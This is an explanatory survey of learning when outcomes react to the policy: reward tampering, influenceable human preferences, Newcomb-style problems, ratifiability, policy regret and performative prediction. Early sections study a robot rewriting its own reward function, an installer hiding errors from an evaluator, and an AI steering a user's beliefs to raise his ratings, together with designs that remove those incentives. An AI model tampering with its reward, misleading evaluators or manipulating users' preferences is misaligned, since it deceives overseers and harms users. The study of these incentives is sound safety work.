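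If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and hence the same best policy. This equivalence is limited, because the counterpart's reward functions can be ones nobody would choose as a goal. For the parents who answer independently, if both would say "banker", the counterpart's reward function is one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

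Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a hypothetical question. A program told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own function and put it there. It gains nothing from this if its goal is instead the function people would have put in the envelope if they had never switched the program on. The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance. If people can change the learning process while the program is running, the process is almost certainly riggable.

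### Tracing the incentive on a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show how to look for such incentives before building a program. They draw a causal influence diagram, with a node for each action, reward and relevant feature of the world, and arrows showing what can affect what. If the diagram is correct, the program can have an incentive to influence a feature only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that feature to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

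In their example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects the function, and the robot can also alter it directly. An ordinary learner sets the function to pay for both and collects everything. On the diagram, a path runs from the robot's action through the reward function to its later rewards. Each of these designs removes a path:

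| Design | Incentive it removes | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with today's reward function, allowing for the fact that later actions will follow a later one | Changing the function to one that pays more | The robot wants to protect today's function, so it avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Plan with today's function as if it would also guide all later actions | Any influence on the function | The function affects the world only through the robot's actions, and rewards depend only on the state of the world |
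| Treat feedback as evidence about what the user intends | Influencing feedback, except to make it more informative | The designer has a correct model of how feedback relates to intentions, even after tampering |
| Maximise the function that the user would have set under a fixed, safe policy | Influencing the actual function, except to learn about the hypothetical one | The robot can predict the hypothetical function, and may ignore a real correction |
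| Reward the robot's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, and plan as if its way of forming beliefs won't change | Feeding the reward function false observations | The reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs track the task |

The designs that still reward gathering information have a further risk, because a robot might interrogate its user to find out what they want.

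*MONA* (2025) applies the same kind of diagram to a program that optimises one step at a time, with an overseer's approval replacing later rewards. It proves that the program has no incentive to control later states and rewards. This rules out schemes that take several steps to work, but the program still has an incentive to influence the immediate approval.

That remaining incentive explains the installer's hidden errors. The installer's action affects the log, which in turn affects the evaluator's verdict. Designers can't remove this path without also removing the feedback, because the evaluator is supposed to read the log.

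### When the policy changes what people want

So far, the evaluator has had fixed preferences. At the help desk, however, friendly chat might gradually lead customers to care less about solutions and more about companionship. Their rising scores would then accurately reflect what they now want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the policy.

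In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterward he would want it to always show them.

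More data would not settle which Bob is right. The best policy remains in dispute even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows both reward functions and exactly how the system changes them. The formal model cannot settle it either, because the same numbers could describe a student who hates the first music lesson and loves the later ones, and most people would approve of that influence.

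Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these six:

| Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob is worthwhile even in one step |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into their old views or make them miserable |
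| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that, and may still reward unwanted influence |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead the person away from it |
| All preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

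Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that respecting people's original wishes is not always the safest choice. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and rates every further step −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it to.

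Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. Bob's system converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead, but not if it plans only one. However, a system with such a short horizon will also choose clickbait, which gets attention now but damages the user's trust later, and a longer horizon helps avoid this. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. They prove that a system optimizing momentary ratings will always bring the change about if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average long-run rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

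Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat preferences as something people continually construct, partly through interacting with AI. On this view, there may be no uninfluenced preference to use as a standard.

The last objective in the table avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of that person's preferences. Some influence can meet this test, so a tutor or a therapy program might pass. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. But the rule needs a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a recommender system that has to show its users something.

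## Theory of payoffs that depend on the policy itself

The help desk's small trial misled its manager because customers later adapted to the new policy. Cautious driverless cars face the same problem, and Bell and colleagues cite reports that other drivers already bully them on real roads. Their model of such situations starts from an older puzzle about a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all this. In the version in *Functional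 Decision Theory* (2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. Yet with a predictor this accurate, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

Bell and colleagues change one detail by having the predictor know the person's policy, meaning the probability of one-boxing, but not how a random choice will turn out. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, whose individual actions can be unpredictable even to someone who can work out their probabilities from the source code.

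The general model is the Newcomblike decision process, a Markov decision process in which the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. It also specifies what an action would earn under policies that never take it. Other parties can respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theorists normally assume that they respond rationally. Bell and colleagues allow this because people reason poorly about rare disasters such as car crashes and have only a rough idea of how a driverless car behaves.

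### Accurate comparisons that favour the worse policy

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of p. The average reward of the whole policy is

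p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which rises with p. Always one-boxing therefore earns 10, and always two-boxing earns 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |

Each row accurately records what the two actions earn under that policy. A decision-maker who acts on the comparison will shift towards two-boxing, see it earn more again, and end up with half the available reward.

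The inverse-probability estimate that worked in the help desk case ranks the two policies in the wrong order here. From a record collected at p = 0.5, it gives a value of 5 for "always one-box" and 10 for "always two-box", when the true values are 10 and 5. This happens even though the record covers both actions equally and every reward in it is correct.

### What a learner can settle on

Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate how much reward each action brings in each state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as any other action, given that this policy is in force.

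The theory assumes that the learner eventually takes, almost always, an action whose estimated value is the highest or close to it. It also assumes that, if the policy settles, the estimates approach the true value of each action under that policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if the learner keeps trying every action, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces an environment that responds smoothly to changes in the policy.

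Suppose a learner settled on one-boxing but still occasionally tried two-boxing. The opaque box would nearly always be full, so two-boxing would earn about 15 and one-boxing about 10. The learner's estimates would come to reflect this, and it would switch. Two-boxing is stable because a learner that rarely one-boxes nearly always finds the opaque box empty when it does. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, even though it has the lowest expected reward.

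Trying neglected actions solved the selective help desk's problem, but in Newcomb's problem exploration drives the learner away from the best policy. Even infinitely many trials of one-boxing do not help if the learner mostly two-boxes, because each trial measures the reward for one-boxing when the predictor expects two-boxing. The learner would have to switch its policy to one-boxing and keep it there to observe the reward of 10.

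A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing because it never discovers the 15. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy has to meet only the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner may end up with the best policy, but only through luck in its early results.

Every Newcomblike decision process that responds smoothly to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, and some have several with very different payoffs. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who draws moves from the learner's policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The ratifiable policies are always choosing a, which earns 2, always choosing b, which earns 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average. A learner that has settled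 on b gets nothing each time it tries a, so its record gives it no reason to change.

### Death in Damascus

In other problems, the best policy is ratifiable. A man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him tomorrow, and he can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided which city to visit, based on an accurate prediction of where the man will be. Whichever city the man chooses, he then has reason to think the other would be safer.

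Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and let Death know the man's policy but not the result of a coin toss. If he stays with probability q, staying earns 10(1 − q) and fleeing earns 10q. The policy earns 20q(1 − q), which peaks at 5 when q = 1/2, while always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the best policy, and it is the only ratifiable one because the two actions are equally good only at q = 1/2.

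Some learners still cannot find the coin-toss policy. An ε-greedy learner chooses the city with the highest estimated reward, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it chooses at random. So it always favours one city. Death goes there, the estimate for that city falls, the learner switches, and the cycle repeats. With ε at 1%, it earns about 0.2 per round, compared with 5 for the coin toss. Even if it spent half its time in each city overall, as a coin-tosser would, its policy at any moment would still be easy to predict.

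A softmax learner can mix more evenly. It gives every action some probability, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours actions with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which the man still gets 5 if Death meets him in Aleppo. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to flee two times in three, which earns about 6.7 on average. They ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds and checked the learner's estimates after 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably found the right mixture as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

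### Learners that never settle

Slow cooling does not always work. In Bell and colleagues' three-action Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. This policy earns about 2.0 per round, while any policy that gives some action a probability below 1/4 earns less than 1/3. But near the equal-probability policy, an action becomes more rewarding as the learner chooses it more often, so any small increase in its probability tends to grow. Bell and colleagues proved that a broad class of learners, including slowly cooling softmax learners, almost surely never converges in this problem.

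Simulations by Bell and colleagues suggest that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the learner's favourite move kept changing, and each cycle took longer than the last. Five runs with a softmax learner also gave evidence against convergence. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

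The learner does better in this game if it never settles on a stable policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 per round, less than any other policy. Always playing rock would earn 0, because the opponent would always play rock too, but it is not ratifiable, since paper would then win every time. As long as an ε-greedy learner with 1% exploration sticks to one move, it draws nearly every round and earns about −0.09. If the learner did stabilise, a manager who took stability as a sign of success would mistake the worst possible result for a good one.

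Bell and colleagues still expect practical systems to build on learners of this kind. Most of a driverless car's surroundings react only to its actions, such as braking, not to its general policy. Some of these learners also find the best mixed strategy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

### Valuing whole policies

A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing policies. If it one-boxes 10% of the time for a long period and then 90% of the time for another, it sees its average reward rise from 5.5 to 9.5.

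*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) makes this comparison with an evolutionary model. The model randomly pairs people with predictors who can observe each person's type. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxers. Selection acts on types, and predictors respond to a person's type before that person chooses, so a type's success reflects the value of its whole policy.

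*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner that faces a series of similar problems and repeats actions that were followed by high rewards. It shows that this leads to evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. This may seem to contradict the theorem of Bell and colleagues, whose learners also repeat actions that have brought high rewards.

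The average reward recorded for each action depends on how the learner's choices relate to the predictions. Suppose the predictor knows the learner's policy in every round. If the learner one-boxes for 100 rounds and then two-boxes for 100 rounds, one-boxing earns 10 per round and two-boxing earns 5, so repeating the action that earned more means one-boxing. If the learner instead tosses a fair coin in each of the 200 rounds, one-boxing earns about 5 and two-boxing about 10, so repeating the action that earned more means two-boxing. Both records contain about equal numbers of each action, but the prediction changed along with the action in the first and stayed the same in the second, where the coin determined the action.

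If the predictor forecasts each action itself with a fixed accuracy, the action and the box's contents are linked in every round. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the chance that the box is full depends only on the action taken. A standard learner will then find that one-boxing pays more.

In a reactive environment, randomising individual actions therefore removes the effect the decision-maker needs to measure. The experimenter has to vary the policy itself to measure that effect, as in the help desk's region-wide trial.

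Comparing whole policies takes many more trials. With ten situations and four possible actions in each, there are over a million policies even without randomisation, but only 40 pairs of situation and action. Bell and colleagues suggest learning a function that predicts reward from a description of the policy, so that a learner could generalise from the policies it has tried, but they leave open how practical this would be. Researchers on performative stability and policy regret study the even harder case in which the environment takes time to react.

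### Which comparison is the right one?

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem mainly because they use different probabilities to evaluate an act. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state of the world given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theorists use the probability that the state would hold if the person performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, ask what would happen if one performed each act, and distinguish an act's value as news from its utility, which measures how effectively it would bring about what the person wants.

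With the 99% predictor, one-boxing has a news value of $990,000 and two-boxing has a news value of $11,000. For the causal calculation, let m be the probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing then has an expected utility of $1,000,000m, and two-boxing has $1,000 more, whatever m is.

The two theories also need different data. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an evidential reasoner can simply record what similar agents chose and received. A causal reasoner needs data from interventions, which show what an action does when something other than the agent's usual decision process determines it.

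The best argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers predictably leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. People who follow a theory of how to get what they want should not foreseeably end up with less of it.

David Lewis, a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The box was already full or empty, and taking only that box would have left them a thousand dollars poorer. On this view, one-boxers did better because the predictor gave them better options as a reward for being irrational.

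The case for causal reasoning is strongest in medical examples. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for some harmless food and a disease. People who eat the food will fall ill more often, but avoiding it would not protect anyone. Abstaining because of this correlation repeats the mistake of crediting reply B for its high success rate when clerks had saved it for the easy messages.

Some evidential theorists answer that a person who notices the craving already has the bad news, and that eating the food adds nothing to it. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this "tickle defence" and also applied it to Newcomb's problem. If people know the beliefs and desires that lead to their choice, they learn nothing more about the prediction from the choice, and evidential theory also recommends two-boxing. But people do not always know their own motives, and a predictor may understand their decision-making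 better than they do.

The disagreement narrows if the person can act before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal decision theorist can accept that cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational, but still consider one-boxing itself irrational. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* goes further and argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. In Spohn's approach, the person reasons with a model that includes how their own beliefs, desires and intentions cause their action.

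Car manufacturers and help desks usually choose a policy before other people respond to it. Their choice causes the response, so causal and evidential theorists should agree that these organizations need to compare whole policies. In the boxes example, both would compare values of 5 + 5p. The philosophical dispute is about someone who must decide whether to follow a policy that the predictor has already seen.

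### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in *The Logic of Decision* to make evidential decision theory give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem. A person should make only decisions that would still look best once they had made them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, states the condition formally. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

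U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the person would have after learning that they will do A. In the theorem about learners, the policy plays the part of the decision, and the actions it selects are the acts.

Skyrms also gives what may be the best argument for the requirement. Suppose a person knows that they will receive some information, update their beliefs on it and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose they also know how they would break any tie. Skyrms proves that this person must already be certain that they will choose a ratifiable act. So anyone who expects to choose an unratifiable act must doubt some part of this description of themselves.

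The requirement also answers Andy Egan's objection to causal decision theory. In his example, an assassin is considering whether to shoot and knows that people who pull the trigger tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Before deciding, the assassin thinks a lesion is unlikely, so shooting looks attractive. Egan objects that causal theory ignores the evidence the decision itself would provide, which a test of ratifiability takes into account.

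A decision problem may have no ratifiable act, which is a serious difficulty. In Skyrms's "Mean Demon" problem, a demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose. The person loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts the first act, 100 if it correctly predicts the second, and nothing if it predicts wrongly. Whichever act the person settles on, the other then looks better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that rules based on ratifiability often give no answer in the cases that motivated them.

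Tossing a coin solves the Damascus problem, but Skyrms points out that the demon might foresee the result, or that randomising might reduce the payoff. Skyrms suggests that a person who recognises that no act is ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest expected utility at the time and accept the regret.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce argue that deliberation in such cases can properly end in a set of probabilities over the acts, but they disagree about whether later regret counts against the resulting act. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both versions because they think deliberation should end in a choice. Joyce also argues that the reasons for wanting a ratifiable decision are causal, so requiring one cannot rescue a purely evidential theory. Jeffrey eventually conceded that this requirement does not make the evidential and causal theories agree in every case.

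J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett replace the yes-or-no test of ratifiability with degrees. With two options, the degree of ratifiability of A is U(A | A) − U(B | A), and the person should choose the option with the higher degree. In the demon's problem, the two acts get −50 and −100, so the person should take the first. In the matching game, always choosing a scores 2 and always choosing b scores 1, so the rule picks the better of the two. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the person will take and that has better prospects than any other.

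Whether rational choice requires ratifiability remains disputed. The role of ratifiability in learning is more secure, because the theorem describes which policies certain programs can end up with, whether or not choosing those policies would be rational. In the box and rock-paper-scissors examples, the policy they can end up with is the one with the lowest reward.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, is another way to choose among whole policies. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent need not give every hypothesis a probability. It chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of the hypotheses left without probabilities. When an observation rules out a course of events, the agent keeps a record of the reward it expected there, so that its later choices stay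 consistent with its original plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held 1, and the opaque box held 10 when full. The predictor read the agent's policy with accuracy α, between 0.5 (pure guessing) and 1. Always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. They report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in the matching game.

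However, they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It therefore knew its environment completely, so its pessimism did not affect the result. Any planner that knew the same facts and compared whole policies would have made the same choices. They also compared the agent with a calculated optimum instead of running a rival agent. They argue that a causal decision theorist would two-box and earn less, and they acknowledge that an evidential one would also one-box.

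In a separate test, the agent did have to learn, but the rewards did not depend on its policy. It had two options. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the option that usually gave more reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for it. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected reward.

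| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the infra-Bayesian agent in settings where the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, and made no difference where the Bayesian agent correctly expected danger. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, but its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's because it kept avoiding an option that was nearly always safe.

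## Theory of comparing policies when the environment reacts over time

The predictors in Newcomblike problems know a policy as soon as it takes effect, but the help desk's customers took months to change their habits. When the environment reacts with a delay, today's reward depends on what the decision-maker has done over a long period. To compare two policies fairly, we then have to compare the histories they would have produced, and the standard definition of regret in learning theory does not do this.

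### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a learner that takes an action X_t in each of T rounds and sees only its own loss, a number between 0 and 1. The loss in round t, written f_t(X_1, …, X_t), can depend on everything the learner has done so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single action y:

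ordinary regret = max_y E Σ [f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

The second term is the loss from playing y in round t after the learner's actual history. Added up over all rounds, it describes somebody who secretly plays y every time while the environment keeps reacting to the learner. Nobody could ever be in that position. Policy regret uses the history that y would itself have created:

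policy regret = E Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

If losses do not depend on past actions, the two definitions give the same number. Otherwise they can differ greatly, because a learner's past actions can also raise the losses of the alternatives it is compared with, which keeps its ordinary regret low. Suppose a rude reply from the help desk always fails, and also makes customers so angry that every reply fails the next day. Polite replies every day would fail 30% of the time. A desk that is rude for 100 days has a total loss of 100. A polite reply would have done better on the first day, but on each of the other 99 days customers were already angry, so it would have failed too. The desk's ordinary regret is therefore only 0.7, while its policy regret is 100 − 30 = 70.

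### Why no learner can always succeed

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Their proof uses an action y that the learner takes in the first round with probability p > 0. The first round has no loss. After that, the loss in every round is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does later.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Playing any other action throughout would have led to no loss, so policy regret is also p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T. With two actions, at least one has a p of 1/2 or more, so policy regret over 1,001 rounds can be 500. Ordinary regret is zero because, in every round, both actions have the same loss given what went before. More careful learning would not help, since the learner has no information when it makes the choice that determines its loss.

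Milder reactions can make particular methods fail. EXP3, a standard algorithm, assigns a probability to each action and lowers that probability when the action does badly. Suppose each action's loss equals the probability EXP3 currently gives it. The probabilities then even out, and with two actions EXP3 loses about 1/2 per round. If the learner had always played one action instead, the probability EXP3 calculates for that action would have fallen, and so would the loss.

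### Holding each action for long enough

Better results are possible if the environment has limited memory, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. An ordinary learning algorithm picks one action for each block, repeats it until the block ends, and then receives the block's average loss as if the block were a single round.

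During the first m rounds of a block, the loss may still reflect the previous block's action. After that, it depends only on the current action, so it is what it would have been if the learner had always used that action. With T/τ blocks of τ rounds each, the affected rounds add at most Tm/τ to regret. The algorithm's own regret is about √(T/τ) measured in blocks, or √(Tτ) measured in rounds. Longer blocks reduce the effect of previous actions but give the algorithm fewer observations. With a finite set of actions, a block length of about T^(1/3) best balances the two, and policy regret is then of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds with m = 1, each block lasts 100 rounds, and the two sources of regret come to about 10,000 each, ignoring constants.

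The learner does not need to know m, because blocks of length T^(1/3) eventually become longer than any fixed memory. Over short periods, however, the blocks may be too short. A desk that changes its policy at most once a day would use blocks of about ten days over 1,000 days. If customers take three months to adapt, the guarantee does not apply.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has used one policy for m episodes in a row, the opponent responds as if the learner had never used any other.

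A trial must therefore run a policy for longer than the environment's memory, and the evaluator should discard the early results. Suppose the help desk extends the policy from its small trial to a whole region, and customers take three months to adapt. The desk solves 72% of problems at first and 57% once they have adapted, compared with 62% under the old policy.

| Length of trial | Average over all months | Average after the first three months |
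|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.72 | no data |
| 6 months | 0.645 | 0.57 |
| 9 months | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0.57 |

A manager who averages all the months needs a trial of more than nine months to find out that the new policy is worse, but would find out in the fourth month by discarding the first three.

### What it costs to find out

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that when losses can drift over time, no method can make policy regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows how fast the best achievable policy regret grows.

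| How losses depend on past actions | Learner sees only its own loss | Learner sees every action's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | √T | √T |
| An extra loss of 1 for each change of action | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Any dependence on the last two or more actions, up to a fixed number | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Any dependence on the whole history | T | T |

Their example of a switching cost is an investor who holds one stock at a time and pays a commission on each trade. The proof uses two actions whose losses rise and fall together at random, with one always lower than the other by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 when T is a million rounds. A learner that stays with one action sees only the shared movement. To detect a gap of 0.01, it has to switch about 10,000 times, which adds 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it may stay with the worse action and lose an extra 0.01 in each of the million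 rounds, which also adds up to 10,000.

This argument depends on the drift. If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can achieve a rate close to √T with very few switches. A help desk whose workload varies with the season faces the harder case, because comparing one block with the next also compares two seasons. It can separate the policy's effect from the season's by keeping the old policy in another region throughout.

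Conditions other than limited memory can also make learning possible. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, require that mistakes be recoverable. An agent that has taken k bad actions and then learns which environment it is in must be able to catch up with one that made no mistakes, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. For any countable family of such environments, they prove that a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but restricts the total size of the environment's reactions to order √T. The environment that reacts to the first action forever violates both conditions.

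### Stable and optimal policies

Machine-learning teams usually deal with a changing environment by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues ask where this process leads. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases after its deployment, then a model θ_S is performatively stable and a model θ_O is performatively optimal if

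θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z ~ D(θ_S)

θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z ~ D(θ)

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* defines the same ideas for decisions over time. Let M(π) be the Markov decision process that results from deploying policy π, and let V(π′, M(π)) be the value of following π′ in it. Then for every alternative π′,

π_S is stable if V(π_S, M(π_S)) ≥ V(π′, M(π_S))

π_O is optimal if V(π_O, M(π_O)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′))

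Stability (a form of ratifiability) and ordinary regret both depend on how each alternative would perform in the environment that the current policy has produced. Optimality and policy regret depend instead on how each alternative would perform in the environment it would itself produce.

The difference can be as large as possible. In an example adapted from a proof in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), a help desk opens on a share θ of evenings. Customers get used to its hours, and evening demand settles at z = 0.75θ. The reward is θz − θ²/2, the benefit of meeting demand minus the cost of staff. For a fixed demand z, the reward is highest at θ = z. The desk starts by opening every evening, and the manager regularly adjusts the hours to the latest demand.

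| Share of evenings open | Demand | Reward | New share chosen | Reward predicted from current demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.141 | 0.56 | 0.158 |
| 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.079 | 0.42 | 0.089 |
| 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.044 | 0.32 | 0.050 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager always measures demand correctly and makes the best choice for it. Each time, the manager expects the change to raise the reward, but the reward falls. The desk ends up closing every evening. This policy is stable because nobody wants evening service any more, so opening would only cost money. It is also the worst policy available, and the best was to open every evening, as the desk did at the start.

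*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits the effect of a new model into learning (its improvement on current data) and steering (the effect of the change it causes in the data). In the manager's first adjustment, learning adds 0.031 to the reward and steering subtracts 0.141. The record contains only the learning part. The paper adds that at a stable point the data are consistent with the model being optimal, but in general they don't show how other models would perform once deployed.

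Retraining can lead to the worst policy even under the conditions that guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the evening example, this requires the factor, which is 0.75, to be below 1. But closing every evening is optimal only if the factor is at most 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1, retraining reliably converges to the worst policy. Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but here the limit is 1.5, which is wider than the full range of θ, from 0 to 1.

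A performatively optimal model can be less well calibrated than a stable one. Suppose, as in the coin-tossing example, that the chance of an event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which is overconfident because the event then happens only 77% of the time. Its squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The optimal model is therefore better only if the decision-maker wants predictable outcomes.

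### Reaching the optimum

An action can look worse on every record and still belong to the optimal policy, like one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In an example from *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. With one choice of numbers, a earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and b earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Whenever θ is above zero, b earns more, so a learner that favors the action with the higher observed reward stops taking a and earns 0.5. If it took a with probability 0.25, it would earn 0.525 on average, because taking a more often raises the reward from b.

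*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required precision. The method creates two variants of the current policy by shifting its probabilities slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction. It deploys both variants and measures each one's value in the environment that variant produces. After repeating this for many directions, it moves the policy towards higher values.

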